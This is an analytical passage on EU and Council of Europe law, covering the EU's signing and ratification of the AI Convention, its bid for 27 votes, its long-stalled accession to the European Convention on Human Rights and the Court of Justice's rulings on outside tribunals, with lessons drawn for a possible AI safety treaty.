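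Portugal denied that the EU had exclusive competence, citing the wording of the convention's national security exclusion. A party need not apply the convention to its national security activities, but on the understanding that it conducts them in line with international law, including human rights law, and respects its own democratic institutions. Portugal concluded that the exclusion is incomplete and that the convention still touches on national security, over which the member states never transferred competence to the EU and which the AI Act leaves out.

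This argument has a basis in the text, but it would probably fail in court. No court has ruled on it yet. The wording mostly refers to duties that states already have under other treaties. The ERTA rule also requires EU legislation to cover the area only to a large extent, so a small gap in coverage would not necessarily defeat the Commission's claim.

The Council had told the Commission to ensure that the convention was signed. The Commission disputed the Council's right to give it instructions. It said the Court of Justice had ruled in April 2024 that arranging the signature of agreements outside foreign policy was already the Commission's prerogative. In the end Věra Jourová, a Commission vice-president, signed for the EU in Vilnius, Eunews reported.

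### What the Council's decision contains

The governments recorded their terms in the recitals of the Council of the EU's *Council Decision on the signing, on behalf of the European Union* (2024). Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for an EU decision. When the Council concluded the convention on 21 April 2026, in Decision 2026/1080, it repeated the terms almost word for word. The Commission's draft had five recitals and the Council's version has nine, and most of the additions protect the governments' role.

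In Recital 5, on competence, the Commission had written that the convention's scope "coincides" with that of the AI Act. The Council of the European Union wrote that the two coincide "to a large extent", and listed other EU laws that cover the rest, on discrimination, personal data, online platforms, political advertising and defective products. It kept the Commission's conclusion that the EU has exclusive competence and that only the EU should therefore become a party.

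The list makes recital 5 less useful as a precedent for a treaty on AI safety. The EU has extensive law on discrimination and personal data, which helped to show that it had already legislated on most of what the AI Convention covers. The Council could not draw up a similar list for a treaty on training runs, because the EU has few laws on that subject apart from the AI Act.

Recital 6 sets out how the EU should vote in the convention's meetings and what should happen if other parties refuse to give it enough votes. Recital 8, the reservation about future agreements, applies to any treaty made in the Council of Europe or another international forum, and to amendments to the AI Convention itself. If the parties proposed an amendment limiting the training of frontier models, the EU would have to reassess who had the power to accept it.

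None of this appears in the four operative articles of the 2026 decision. They approve the convention and the EU's declarations, provide that the EU will implement the convention only through the AI Act and other EU law, and set the date the decision takes effect. The Court of Justice has held that recitals have no binding force of their own. If the Commission ignored the compromise, a government that wanted to enforce it would have to rely on the duty of sincere cooperation or on the political damage to the Commission.

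### One vote or 27

The convention creates a Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting at which the parties can recommend how to interpret the text, discuss amendments and help settle disputes. The convention does not specify how many votes each party will have. Under Article 23, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the conference must adopt its own rules of procedure by consensus within 12 months of the convention's entry into force.

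If each party had one vote, the EU, with about 450 million inhabitants, would have the same voting weight as San Marino. The member states would have given up their own seats and would share one vote instead of the 27 they had expected. Under Recital 6, the EU should therefore first seek 27 votes, which the Commission would cast after coordinating with the member states' governments. If the EU cannot obtain them "despite its best efforts", the Commission should propose that the member states join the convention alongside the EU. Article 2(1) TFEU allows the EU to empower them to do so.

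Other parties have reason to resist the first aim. By late October 2026, 20 states besides the EU had signed. If all of them ratified and the EU had 27 votes, it would hold 57 per cent of the votes, enough to win any simple majority vote alone. With one vote, it would hold less than 5 per cent. Because the rules must be adopted by consensus, any one party could block the EU's request.

The fallback gives the EU some leverage over a party that refused it 27 votes, because the refusal could eventually lead 27 more states to join. Article 30 opens the convention to every member of the Council of Europe, so the other parties could not keep France or Poland out if the EU allowed them to join. Seven signatories, including Ukraine, Moldova and Montenegro, are candidates for EU membership and are unlikely to want this dispute.

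The fallback, however, depends on a proposal from the Commission, which did not promise to make one. In its 2024 statement the Commission promised to strive for 27 votes and, if it failed, to consider "other appropriate courses of action". It insisted that nothing in the decision should interfere with its right to choose what to propose. France read the same recital as a commitment to a two-step process. It warned that if the EU obtained neither 27 votes nor membership for its states, France would consider the EU's interests poorly defended and would examine "all appropriate steps", which it did not specify.

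The EU could be slow to use its 27 votes. The Council must take part in forming any EU position in the conference. Before the conference adopts an act with legal effects, the Commission must propose a position and the Council must adopt it by a formal decision. Each member government may send one representative with the EU delegation, but only the Commission will vote. France asked that delegations have enough time to negotiate each position. If the conference met to recommend emergency measures against a newly discovered ability of an AI model, Norway could vote that day, while the EU might first have to arrange a vote among 27 governments.

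The member states keep one direct route to influence because all 27, unlike the EU, have a seat on the Committee of Ministers, which must approve any amendment to the convention under Article 28. Every party must then accept the amendment before it takes effect. If the EU used the fallback and its members joined, an amendment would need up to 27 more acceptances, and one reluctant parliament among them could block it. This procedure would be too slow for the technical thresholds of a treaty that has to keep up with AI.

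### Four ratifications short

The EU ratified the convention 20 months after signing it. On 3 June 2025, nine months after the signing ceremony in Vilnius, the Commission proposed that the EU conclude the convention. The European Parliament consented on 11 March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions. The Council of the EU adopted its decision six weeks later, and the EU ratified on 15 May at a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

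That ratification did not bring the convention into force. Article 30 requires five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, and the EU's counts only towards the five. Once these are in place, three months must pass, and the convention enters into force on the first day of the following month. Ratifications by the EU's 27 member states could count towards the three, but recital 5 keeps those states out of the convention.

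| Group | Eligible to sign | Signed | Ratified | Can help supply the three Council of Europe ratifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU member states | 27 | 0 | 0 | Not while the EU alone may join |
| Other Council of Europe members | 19 | 15 | 0 | Yes |
| The EU | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Other states that took part in the drafting | 11 | 5 | 0 | No |

The signature and ratification counts come from the Dutch Treaty Database as of 23 October 2026. The Council of Europe's list, in a version from before Albania signed on 15 June, also shows the EU as the only party.

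Four more ratifications are therefore needed, and at least three must come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU. Fifteen of the 19 have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and very small states such as Andorra and Liechtenstein. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have not signed. The fourth ratification could come from the same group or from Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States or Uruguay, the five signatory states outside the Council of Europe.

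If four states had ratified in December 2026, the convention would have entered into force on 1 April 2027, and the conference would have had until the spring of 2028 to agree its rules. The EU would not have known for certain whether it had its 27 votes until the conference agreed those rules. The fallback in recital 6 cannot help to bring the convention into force, because the Commission is supposed to propose letting member states join only after the EU has failed to get its votes. The conference that decides on votes cannot meet as a body until the convention is in force.

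Some websites wrongly report that the convention took effect in 2025. An August 2025 update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway as having ratified and gives 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force. Under Article 30, that date would require a fifth ratification in July 2025. The Dutch database shows no ratification before the EU's in May 2026, and France has not signed.

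### How much of the delay is legal

The quarrel of July and August 2024 caused no delay, since the EU signed on the first possible day. The earlier dispute over the mandate postponed a negotiating round from November 2022 to February 2023, and according to Hoxtell, serious talks started some months after that. The rules on competence allowed the Commission to hold up the talks, but its main motive was to finish more of the AI Act first. Had the Act already been law in 2022, the Commission would have had much less reason to wait.

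Nearly all of the 20 months between the EU's signature and its ratification passed in two stages, the nine months before the Commission proposed conclusion and the nine months before Parliament voted. The dispute over competence had little to do with the gap. Governments had settled their terms in August 2024 and did not reopen them, and the Council did not have to wait for an opinion from the Court of Justice, as it did with the Singapore agreement.

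The exclusion of the 27 member states has a more lasting effect. An older Council of Europe treaty, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, gives an idea of its size. It opened for signature in November 2001 with the same threshold of five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. The first five came from Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania, and the fifth came in March 2004, 28 months after the opening. All except Albania are now EU members. If the EU had had its present membership then and had joined alone, only Albania of the five could have ratified.

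By early December 2026 the AI Convention had been open for signature for 27 months. Nobody can know whether three EU governments would have ratified it by then if they had been free to, and several might have waited until they had put the AI Act into practice. Still, three willing parliaments are easier to find among 46 states than among 19, and the 27 that EU law prevents from ratifying include many of Europe's larger and richer states.

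This loss is partly offset because a single ratification now commits the EU to apply the convention in 27 countries once it enters into force. If the convention had been a mixed agreement, covering all 27 would have required approval from every national parliament, as full application of the trade agreement with Canada still does.

EU law also does not explain why none of the 15 other European signatories had ratified by late October. Any three of them and one more signatory from anywhere could have brought the convention into force by ratifying it. Some of their reasons are administrative. Switzerland's government decided in February 2025 to ratify, but gave its officials until the end of 2026 to prepare a draft law for public consultation. Parliament can vote only after that.

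Political support for the convention has also weakened. Hoxtell found that early enthusiasm for binding rules had given way to concern about economic competitiveness and national security. The United States is now unlikely to become a party, although its negotiators shaped much of the text, including the choice it gives each party over private companies. The convention can enter into force without the United States, but other governments have less reason to ratify it and pass any new laws needed to comply if it does not bind the country with the largest AI companies.

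In November 2025, Hoxtell still thought the convention would probably gain enough ratifications. One incentive to ratify is that the first parties will write the rules of procedure, including the rule on the EU's votes. States that want to limit the EU to one vote must join in time to object, and states that want to please the EU also have reason to join early.

The negotiators could have avoided part of the problem. They set the ratification threshold in spring 2024, several months before the Council of the EU decided that 27 of the eligible states would not ratify. Drafters of an AI safety treaty could wait for the EU to settle who will sign before they choose a threshold, or count an EU ratification as equal to those of the member states it replaces. Suppose the example agreement had no military clause, so that the EU might sign alone, and required ratification by 20 states. If the EU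 did sign alone, none of its 27 member states would count towards the threshold, though together they could have met it.

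## Why the EU has still not joined the European Convention on Human Rights

The EU joined the AI Convention without asking the Court of Justice for an opinion, which was easier because the AI Convention has no court of its own. The European Convention on Human Rights has the Strasbourg Court, whose judgments bind the parties. All 27 EU members accept that court's authority, and the founding treaties have required the EU itself to join since December 2009. Seventeen years later it still has not joined, mainly because the Court of Justice rejected the terms governments had agreed for its entry.

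Because the EU has not joined the Convention, the Strasbourg Court dismisses complaints against the EU itself, according to *EU accession to the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a guide from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The Court will hear a complaint against a member state that applied EU law, but it examines the case only lightly if the state had no discretion. This approach comes from a case about an aircraft that Ireland impounded in 1993. A Turkish airline, Bosphorus, had leased the aircraft from Yugoslavia's national carrier, and a European sanctions regulation required Ireland to seize it. In 2005 the Court ruled for Ireland, presuming that European law protected rights about as well as the Convention did. If the European Community had been a party to the Convention, it could have joined Ireland as a defendant and answered for its own regulation.

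### From no power to a duty

The institutions in Brussels had discussed joining the Convention since the late 1970s. In April 1994 the Council asked the Court of Justice whether the Community could do so. Because nobody had yet drafted an agreement, *Opinion 2/94 of the Court of Justice* (1996) decided only whether the Community had the power to join. The judges could not decide whether joining would be compatible with the founding treaties without knowing how the Community would submit to the Strasbourg Court.

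The judges held that the Community had no power to join the Convention. The founding treaties gave it no general power to make rules or conclude conventions on human rights. They contained a fallback clause for needs their drafters had not foreseen, but the judges ruled that it could not support a change with such constitutional implications. The member states would have to amend the treaties before the Community could join.

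Amending the EU treaties to allow accession took more than 13 years. A proposed EU constitution would have required the EU to join, but French and Dutch voters rejected it in 2005. The Lisbon Treaty kept the requirement, and Article 6(2) of the Treaty on European Union now provides that the EU "shall accede" to the Convention. Under Protocol 8 to the EU's founding treaties, accession must not change the powers of the EU or its institutions, must preserve the "specific characteristics" of EU law, and must not affect Article 344 TFEU. The Convention also had to be amended, because only states could join it. The Council of Europe adopted that amendment in 2004, but it took effect only in June 2010, after Russia had become the last party to ratify it.

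Negotiations began in 2010 in a group of 14 experts, half of them from EU countries, and continued from 2012 among all 47 states then in the Council of Europe. The negotiators settled a draft accession agreement on 5 April 2013. European Law Blog's *On the Rocky Road to Accession* (2013) described accession as still a long way off, with an opinion from the Court of Justice needed next and then a unanimous vote in the Council of the EU.

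In July 2013, the Commission asked the Court of Justice whether the draft accession agreement was compatible with the EU treaties. Of the 28 member governments, 24 took part in the case. Several disputed details, but none urged the Court to reject the draft. Advocate General Kokott thought it could stand if the negotiators clarified certain points. On 18 December 2014, the Full Court of 25 judges held that the agreement was incompatible with the treaties.

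### What the judges accepted and what they refused

In *Opinion 2/13 of the Court* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that the EU may submit to an international court, and that the Strasbourg Court's reading of the Convention would bind every EU institution, including the Court of Justice itself. Its objections to the draft accession agreement rested on the autonomy of EU law, the doctrine that no outside body may give binding rulings on EU law or on how powers are divided within the EU. The judges found several ways in which the draft might let the Strasbourg Court do this by accident. They also criticized the draft for treating the EU like a state, although the EU's members had agreed that EU law would govern their relations with one another on the subjects it covers.

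FRA counts 11 problems in the opinion. Nearly five years passed before the Commission told the Council of Europe, in October 2019, that the EU was ready to resume talks. The pandemic delayed the first meetings, and in March 2022 the Council of Europe expelled Russia, which left 46 states in the negotiations. According to the Council of Europe's *Report to the CDDH* (its steering committee on human rights, 2023), the negotiators reached a unanimous provisional agreement in March 2023 on everything except foreign and security policy.

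### Stricter national standards and mutual trust

Article 53 of the Convention leaves states free to protect rights more strongly than the Convention requires. EU law sometimes forbids this. In 2013 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of Stefano Melloni, whom an Italian court had convicted of fraud in his absence. Spain's constitution protected him better than EU law did, and Spanish judges asked whether they could refuse to hand him over unless Italy allowed a retrial. The Court of Justice ruled that they could not, because a stricter national standard would undermine the European arrest warrant. After accession the Convention would be part of EU law, and the Court feared that a country in Spain's position might use Article 53 to argue again for applying its own stricter standard.

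The risk was rather remote, since Article 53 only prevents the Convention from being used to lower protection and does not release anyone from a duty under EU law. It was also easy to remove. The 2023 draft provides that Article 53 does not stop parties from "jointly applying a legally binding common level of protection", as long as that level is no lower than the Convention's own.

Mutual trust was a harder problem. Except in unusual circumstances, EU countries must presume that other EU countries respect fundamental rights, and may not check whether they do. The Convention, however, makes each state responsible for what it does to a person, including sending that person somewhere dangerous. Suppose a Romanian court asks France to surrender a convicted man, and he says that the prison awaiting him is inhumane. EU law would normally require France to trust Romania, but France could breach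 the Convention by surrendering him without checking. The Court of Justice thought that accession might upset the balance between EU members by requiring them to check on one another even where EU law forbade it.

The two courts have since moved closer together. In 2016 the Court of Justice accepted that a judge must look into prison conditions when there is solid evidence of a problem. In 2021 the Strasbourg Court found that France had broken the Convention by surrendering a man to Romania despite such evidence. The new Article 6 of the draft reflects this convergence but does not settle which court would prevail if they diverged again. It provides that accession "shall not affect the application of the principle of mutual trust" and that "the protection of human rights guaranteed by the Convention shall be ensured", so the Court of Justice could rely on the first provision and the Strasbourg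 Court on the second.

An AI treaty could meet the same objection if it required France to retest a system that Ireland had approved, while EU law required France to accept Ireland's approval.

### Questions that might reach Strasbourg first

When the highest court in an EU country is unsure what EU law means, it must normally ask the Court of Justice, whose answer binds it. The Court calls this procedure the keystone of the EU's judicial system. Protocol 16 to the Convention lets the highest national courts ask the Strasbourg Court for advice on human rights questions. The Court of Justice worried that a supreme court with a question about, for example, the right to a fair trial might send it to Strasbourg instead, although the EU's own Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees the same right.

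The objection about Protocol 16 surprised many people, because the EU was not going to join that protocol. States began signing it only in October 2013, six months after the negotiators had finished, and it was not yet in force when the judges ruled. The 2023 draft deals with the objection by treating a court in an EU country as not one of the "highest courts" under the protocol if its question falls within the field of EU law. The court would have to ask the Court of Justice instead, and the losing party could still complain to the Strasbourg Court afterwards.

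Lawsuits between governments raised a similar issue. Article 33 of the Convention lets one state sue another in Strasbourg, so Austria could bring a case today if it believed that Hungary was mistreating asylum seekers. After accession, the Convention would be part of EU law, which already covers asylum, so the case would become a dispute about EU law. Article 344 TFEU reserves such disputes between member states for the Court of Justice.

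The 2013 draft accession agreement made clear that the Convention would not prevent EU members from taking such disputes to the Court of Justice. The Court held that the "very existence" of the possibility of going to Strasbourg still undermined Article 344, and that only expressly excluding such cases would be enough. This meant writing the prohibition into a treaty with countries that have no stake in it. The Greek government had argued that an exclusion was pointless because Article 344 already prohibited member states from taking these cases to Strasbourg. That was a reasonable point, since the Commission can sue a member state that breaks the rule.

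Under the new draft accession agreement, the EU and its members may not sue each other under Article 33 of the Convention, and members may not use it against each other where the dispute concerns EU law. If it is unclear whether a dispute concerns EU law, the Strasbourg Court must give the EU time to assess the question. *Between lights and shadows*, an article in the Italian law journal *Eurojus*, points out that the draft does not name the institution that will make this assessment or define its consequences. The Council of Europe's *Final consolidated version of the draft accession instruments* (2023) adds that any part of the case unrelated to EU law can continue.

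### Who answers for a breach

EU institutions write much of the law that national officials apply, so a person whose rights are violated may not know whether to sue the country or the EU. The negotiators designed the co-respondent mechanism to solve this problem. If someone sues either the country or the EU and the complaint calls an EU rule into question, the other can join the case as a second defendant, and the judgment binds both. In the Bosphorus case, the mechanism would have let the EU join Ireland as a defendant, because the case concerned an EU regulation.

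The Court of Justice objected to three details:

- **Admission.** The 2013 draft let the Strasbourg Court decide whether a request to join was plausible. To decide that, it would have had to examine how EU law divides powers between the EU and its members.
- **Reservations.** When a state joins the Convention, it can exempt some of its laws from a particular article. Under the 2013 draft, a member state could have shared the blame for breaching an article from which it had validly exempted itself.
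- **Sharing the blame.** The Strasbourg Court could have held only one defendant responsible, after hearing their reasons. That again meant judging who had which powers under EU law. The Court of Justice held that this would remain true even if the EU and the member state had agreed on the answer beforehand.

The 2023 draft gives these decisions to the EU. The Strasbourg Court must admit a co-respondent if the EU submits a reasoned assessment that the conditions are met, and the commentary describes the EU's conclusion as "determinative and authoritative". Reservations to the Convention still apply. If the Court finds a breach, it must hold the EU and the member state jointly responsible, and they can agree between themselves how to divide any compensation.

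Nobody could force the EU to join a case, although it would declare on signing that it will do so whenever the conditions are met. In 2014 the Austrian government wanted a binding rule of EU law to guarantee this. Applicants could comment on the EU's assessment of whether they are met, but they could not appeal against it. The 46 governments conceded a good deal here, since a defendant does not usually decide whether it should be party to a case.

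If the EU joined, the Committee of Ministers would check whether it complied with judgments against it. The EU would have one vote there, and in these cases EU law would oblige its 27 members to vote with it. Together they would have 28 of the 47 votes, so the EU could protect itself from criticism. The 2023 draft therefore changes the majorities required. Closing a case would require, among other conditions, a majority of the votes cast by countries outside the EU. Twelve votes, a quarter of the committee, could send the EU back to the Strasbourg Court for failing to comply, so the 19 non-EU countries could do this alone. The draft's commentary states that these rules are not a precedent for other Council of Europe conventions, so they do not settle the dispute over the EU's votes under the AI Convention.

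### A pause for the Court of Justice

A national court may apply an EU rule without consulting the Court of Justice, and the losing party may then take the case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. After accession, the Strasbourg court would be judging an EU rule that the Court of Justice had never reviewed. For such cases the negotiators created the prior involvement procedure, which would pause the Strasbourg case while the Court of Justice examined the rule.

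The judges found two faults in the procedure. First, the 2013 draft did not make clear who would decide whether the Court of Justice had already dealt with the point. If the Strasbourg Court decided, it would be interpreting the Court of Justice's case law. Second, for ordinary EU legislation, the procedure let the Court of Justice decide only whether a rule was valid, not what it meant. Suppose an EU regulation on police databases could mean either that officers must delete a suspect's data after acquittal or that they may keep it. If the Strasbourg Court had to pick a reading before deciding whether the regulation respected privacy, it would be giving a binding interpretation of EU law.

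The negotiators changed the commentary and left the article itself almost unchanged. Under the new commentary, the EU decides whether a pause is necessary, and the Court of Justice may rule on the meaning of EU law as well as its validity. Eurojus doubts that this change is secure, because the Commission's new request for an opinion covers the agreement but does not mention its accompanying documents. In 2014 the judges did read the earlier commentary, but as evidence of a defect.

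According to the commentary, the Court of Justice is expected to rule within six to eight months under an accelerated procedure. Human rights cases often take years, so a pause of that length is tolerable. Under the example agreement, however, the training run that the tribunal was asked to halt could finish before the pause ends.

### Acts that the Court of Justice cannot review

The negotiators in Strasbourg could not resolve the objection about the common foreign and security policy, because it stems from the EU's founding treaties. Governments run this policy mostly by unanimous agreement, and the treaties prevent the Court of Justice from reviewing most of it. The Court can still rule on the boundary between foreign policy and the EU's other powers, and it can review sanctions against particular people or companies.

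Under the 2013 draft, a person harmed by one of these acts could have complained to the Strasbourg Court, which would have been the only international court able to judge the EU's conduct. The Court of Justice held that the EU cannot give that task exclusively to a court outside its own system.

The governments had foreseen this problem and disagreed about it. The Commission urged the judges to read their powers broadly enough to cover any act that could be challenged in Strasbourg. The French government replied that the Court could not take on a power it lacked under the founding treaties, even to close a gap in the protection of individuals. France, Poland, Finland and Sweden expected national courts to fill the gap, since under the draft the acts of national officials and soldiers are attributed to their own states, even on an EU operation. The judges did not settle the argument. They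 noted that they had "not yet had the opportunity" to define the limits of their power, and that it was enough for their ruling that some acts fell outside it.

An amendment to the founding treaties could give the Court of Justice full powers over foreign policy, but all 27 members would have to ratify it. Exempting the EU's foreign policy from the Strasbourg Court would give the EU a privilege no other party has, and the negotiators had agreed to keep all parties equal. The remaining possibility was for the Court of Justice to interpret its own powers more broadly. In March 2023 the EU told the other governments that it would solve the problem internally. They agreed to wait, but withheld final consent until they had seen the solution.

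Part of a solution came from a court case about Kosovo. The claimants, known as KS and KD, are relatives of people who disappeared or were killed there in 1999. They complained that Eulex, the EU's police and justice mission in Kosovo, had failed to investigate properly. The mission's human rights panel agreed that Eulex had violated their rights, but they got no redress, so they sued the EU for damages. In 2021 the EU's lower court, the General Court, ruled that it had no jurisdiction because the mission was part of the EU's foreign policy.

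On 10 September 2024 the Court of Justice partly overturned that ruling. It held that EU judges cannot review acts directly related to political or strategic choices in foreign policy, but can review other acts, including for breaches of fundamental rights. The General Court could therefore hear complaints about matters such as the lack of legal aid in proceedings before the panel, but not about the decision to end the mission's executive powers, which was a political choice.

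Even where EU judges have jurisdiction, access to them is uneven. Staff of EU security missions can bring some employment disputes to the EU courts, but the route depends on their contracts. Since September 2024, contracted staff who want to appeal to the Court of Justice must show that their case raises an issue significant for EU law as a whole, while staff seconded by governments do not have to. Kunst (2026) argues in *How the New Appeal Filtering Mechanism in the EU Courts Affects Judicial Review* that this further restricts contracted staff's chances of judicial review.

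### Opinion 1/25

The Commission returned to the Court of Justice on 21 November 2025, 14 months after the KS and KD judgment, to ask whether the revised draft is compatible with the founding treaties. The EU's Official Journal published the question on 26 January 2026. The Commission's full reasoning is not public, but the judgment probably encouraged it to ask, since the governments had not amended the founding treaties or announced any other solution.

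The Court must first decide whether the request is admissible. Article 218(11) allows it to examine an "envisaged" agreement, and in 2014 it found this condition met because the negotiators had agreed in principle on every document. The 2023 text lacks a solution for foreign policy. In April 2023, the Council of Europe's steering committee declined to approve the package and sent it to the governments for information only. Eurojus raises the possibility that the Commission may have submitted an incomplete draft, or that a finished version may exist but remain unpublished, though it has no evidence for the latter. It still considers a refusal to rule unlikely, because the rest of the text is almost final. The judges might tell the Commission what to change, and the Commission could submit another request later.

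In 1996 the Court declined to judge whether accession was compatible with EU law because no agreement had been drafted, and in 2014 it ruled against a draft that 47 governments had already agreed on. If it now agrees to review a draft that is complete except for one issue, negotiators of an AI treaty could ask it about the most doubtful clause, such as the one creating a tribunal, before they had traded concessions on everything else.

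The Court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026. In the previous case it gave its opinion seven months after the hearing. If it took about as long this time, it would give its next opinion in July 2027.

### Should the Court refuse again?

In 2014 the Court of Justice would not let the Strasbourg Court review EU foreign policy acts that the Court of Justice could not review itself. Butler (2026) thinks that decision was bold but right, and argues in *Why the Court of Justice Should Say No Again to EU Accession* that the Court should reject accession again. Butler observes that the founding treaties still organise foreign policy in the same way.

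The observation is correct, but the case law matters as well as the treaty text. In 2014 the EU Court of Justice had not yet defined the limits of its power over foreign policy, and in KS and KD it did. The gap between what it can review and what the Strasbourg Court could review after accession is smaller than it seemed. The gap may be smaller still in practice, because the Strasbourg Court is cautious about foreign policy decisions. In 2006 the Strasbourg Court accepted that Italian judges could refuse to hear claims from victims of a NATO air strike on Belgrade.

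The Court of Justice still could not review some acts, though. If the EU's governments chose a strategy that foreseeably led to deaths, the victims' families might persuade the Strasbourg Court to hear a case that the Court of Justice could not. Under the reasoning of the 2014 opinion, one category of such acts was enough to reject a draft. The judges can approve the new draft only if they relax that principle or conclude that the remaining acts would never breach the Convention. Whether or not the principle was sound, Butler's conclusion follows from the 2014 opinion more easily than the Commission's does.

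*The Reinterpretation of TFEU Article 344 in Opinion 2/13* recalls that nobody seems to have expected the EU Court of Justice to reject the draft accession agreement in such uncompromising terms, and that EU lawyers widely disapproved of the opinion online. In *The potential threat to human rights protection posed by the CJEU*, Peers accused the judges of putting the features of EU law ahead of the values on which the EU was founded. According to *When caveats turn into locks*, the judges accepted accession in theory but made the draft very difficult to renegotiate.

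The critics have a strong case on foreign policy. The Court of Justice could not review certain acts, and its ruling meant that the Strasbourg Court could not review them as EU acts either. That protects the Court of Justice's place in the system, but it does not help people like KS and KD, who had sought redress for years before the Court let part of their claim proceed. The objections about Protocol 16 and lawsuits between member states were also hard to justify as reasons for blocking the whole agreement, since the EU could have dealt with both through its own rules.

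On other points the criticism goes too far. The member governments wrote into Protocol 8 the condition that accession must preserve the specific characteristics of EU law, and the Court had to apply it. Its objection to the co-respondent mechanism was a fair reading of that condition, because the draft would have required the Strasbourg Court to assess how powers were divided between the EU and its member states. Renegotiation also proved possible. Glas (2025), in *Friendly Settlements and Unilateral Declarations in Cases Involving EU law*, considers that the 2023 draft addresses every issue except foreign policy. The other governments took 14 meetings to agree on it, most of them during the COVID-19 pandemic.

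### Seventeen years under a duty to join

Few treaty projects have had better conditions than the EU's accession to the Convention. The EU was legally obliged to join, every government concerned had approved a text, and the parties already had a working court and 60 years of case law. The table shows how the time was spent after the obligation took effect.

| Period | Length | Stage |
|---|---|---|
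| December 2009 to April 2013 | 3 years 4 months | Mandates and first negotiation |
| April 2013 to December 2014 | 1 year 8 months | Request to the Court of Justice and Opinion 2/13 |
| December 2014 to October 2019 | 4 years 10 months | No negotiations |
| October 2019 to March 2023 | 3 years 5 months | Restart and second negotiation |
| March 2023 to November 2025 | 2 years 8 months | Search for a solution on foreign policy |
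| Since November 2025 | 1 year | Opinion 1/25 |

Negotiating with other countries took up less than seven of the 17 years. The EU spent the rest on proceedings in the Court of Justice and on deciding how to respond to them. The five-year break after 2014 was a political choice, not an order of the Court, but governments had little reason to hurry back to talks when the same Court would examine the result.

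Even if the opinion is favourable, the other governments must still give their final consent, and the EU must write internal rules for accession, for example on who decides that it should become a co-respondent. The Council must then agree unanimously, the European Parliament must consent, and all 27 members must approve the decision under their own constitutions. The agreement takes effect only when the EU and all 46 states have ratified it, so any one national parliament could stop it. If the opinion is unfavourable, the EU will have to renegotiate again or amend its founding treaties.

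The example agreement would start from a weaker position, because the EU's founding treaties do not oblige it to join an AI treaty. The agreement's tribunal and military clause would also raise the same two sensitive issues, outside judges and foreign policy. The Council of Europe's members had a reason to be patient, because they wanted the EU to answer to the court that already judged them. They agreed to let the EU decide when it should appear as a defendant and to wait while the EU's own judges considered a case. The United States and China would have to make similar concessions to a bloc whose court they do not belong to, on a subject where they suspect each other of cheating.

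## Overlapping courts and rule books in an AI treaty

In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice rejected the draft agreement for the EU to join the European Convention on Human Rights, but in 2019 it approved an outside tribunal that can order the EU to pay damages. Its rulings since 1991 together provide a test that negotiators could apply to an AI tribunal before signing a treaty. A treaty without a tribunal can also conflict with EU law, because it would often regulate the same conduct as the AI Act, and the EU usually insists that its own rules apply among its members.

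### How the Court of Justice judges outside tribunals

In 1991 the European Community planned to extend most of its single market to the seven countries of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA). The draft agreement copied large parts of Community law word for word and created a new court to interpret them, with judges from both the Court of Justice and the EFTA countries. In Opinion 1/91 (reported as *Re the Draft Treaty on a European Economic Area*), the Court of Justice accepted that a treaty may set up its own court and that this court's decisions may bind the Court of Justice, but it rejected the court in the draft.

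The Court of Justice's main objection to the proposed European Economic Area court was that its reading of rules copied from Community law would influence how the Community read the originals. The same words can mean different things in two treaties, because judges also consider each treaty's aims, and the Community's founding treaties aim at much more than free trade. The new court would also have decided whether "Contracting Party" in a particular clause meant the Community, its member states or both, and so would have ruled on how they divide their powers. Sharing judges between the two courts did not solve the problem, because the Court of Justice thought those judges would struggle to keep an open mind when reading the same provision in two different ways. The negotiators dropped the joint court, and the Court of Justice approved a revised agreement in April 1992.

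Ten years later, in *Opinion 1/00* (2002) on a planned aviation agreement with 12 neighbouring countries, the Court reduced this reasoning to two conditions. A treaty must not alter the essential character of the Community institutions' powers, and its procedures must not bind those institutions, when they act internally, to a particular reading of Community rules that the treaty copies. The aviation agreement met both conditions. The member states were not parties, so no outside body could rule on their powers. A committee of the parties would handle disputes without affecting the Court's case law. If it failed to settle a dispute within three months, the disputing parties could refer it to the Court for a binding ruling. Most of the 12 countries had reason to accept the EU's judges because they were about to join the EU, but the United States and China have no such reason.

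The MOX Plant case added the rule that when treaty terms have become Community law, EU members must take disputes with each other about them to the European Court of Justice. Britain had built a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, to make nuclear fuel from plutonium and uranium oxides. Ireland feared radioactive pollution, and in 2001 it took the United Kingdom, then an EU member, to arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, to which both countries and the Community were parties. The Commission sued Ireland, with British support, and won in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (2006). The court held that Community legislation already covered most of the subjects on which Ireland relied, so those parts of the convention had become Community law. It also found that Ireland had breached its obligations by asking the arbitrators to apply Community directives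 and by not first informing and consulting the Community institutions. Ireland dropped the arbitration in 2007, before the arbitrators had decided whether Britain had broken the convention.

Lawsuits between companies raised a different problem. Under a 2009 draft, the EU, its members and other European countries would have created a patent court with exclusive power over many such cases. Article 344 TFEU did not prevent this, because it covers only disputes that member states bring. In its *Opinion on unified patent litigation system* (2011), the Court objected that the patent court would apply EU law in place of national courts, and that only the patent court could send questions about patents to Luxembourg. If the patent court misapplied EU law, the Commission could not sue any member state, and the injured company could not claim damages from one. Both remedies are available when a national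 court seriously misapplies EU law. EU members later set up a patent court that only they can join, which opened in June 2023.

Arbitration between investors and governments raised the same problem inside the EU. Achmea, a Dutch insurer, had invested in Slovakia before the Slovak government restricted profits from health insurance. In 2012 arbitrators awarded it €22.1 million under a 1991 treaty between the Netherlands and Czechoslovakia. The arbitration had its seat in Frankfurt, so Slovakia asked German courts to annul the award, and they referred the matter to the Court of Justice. In March 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that an arbitration clause like the one in this treaty breaches EU law when it applies between two member states. The court reasoned that the arbitrators might have to interpret EU law but could not refer questions to it, and that national courts could review their awards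 only to a limited extent.

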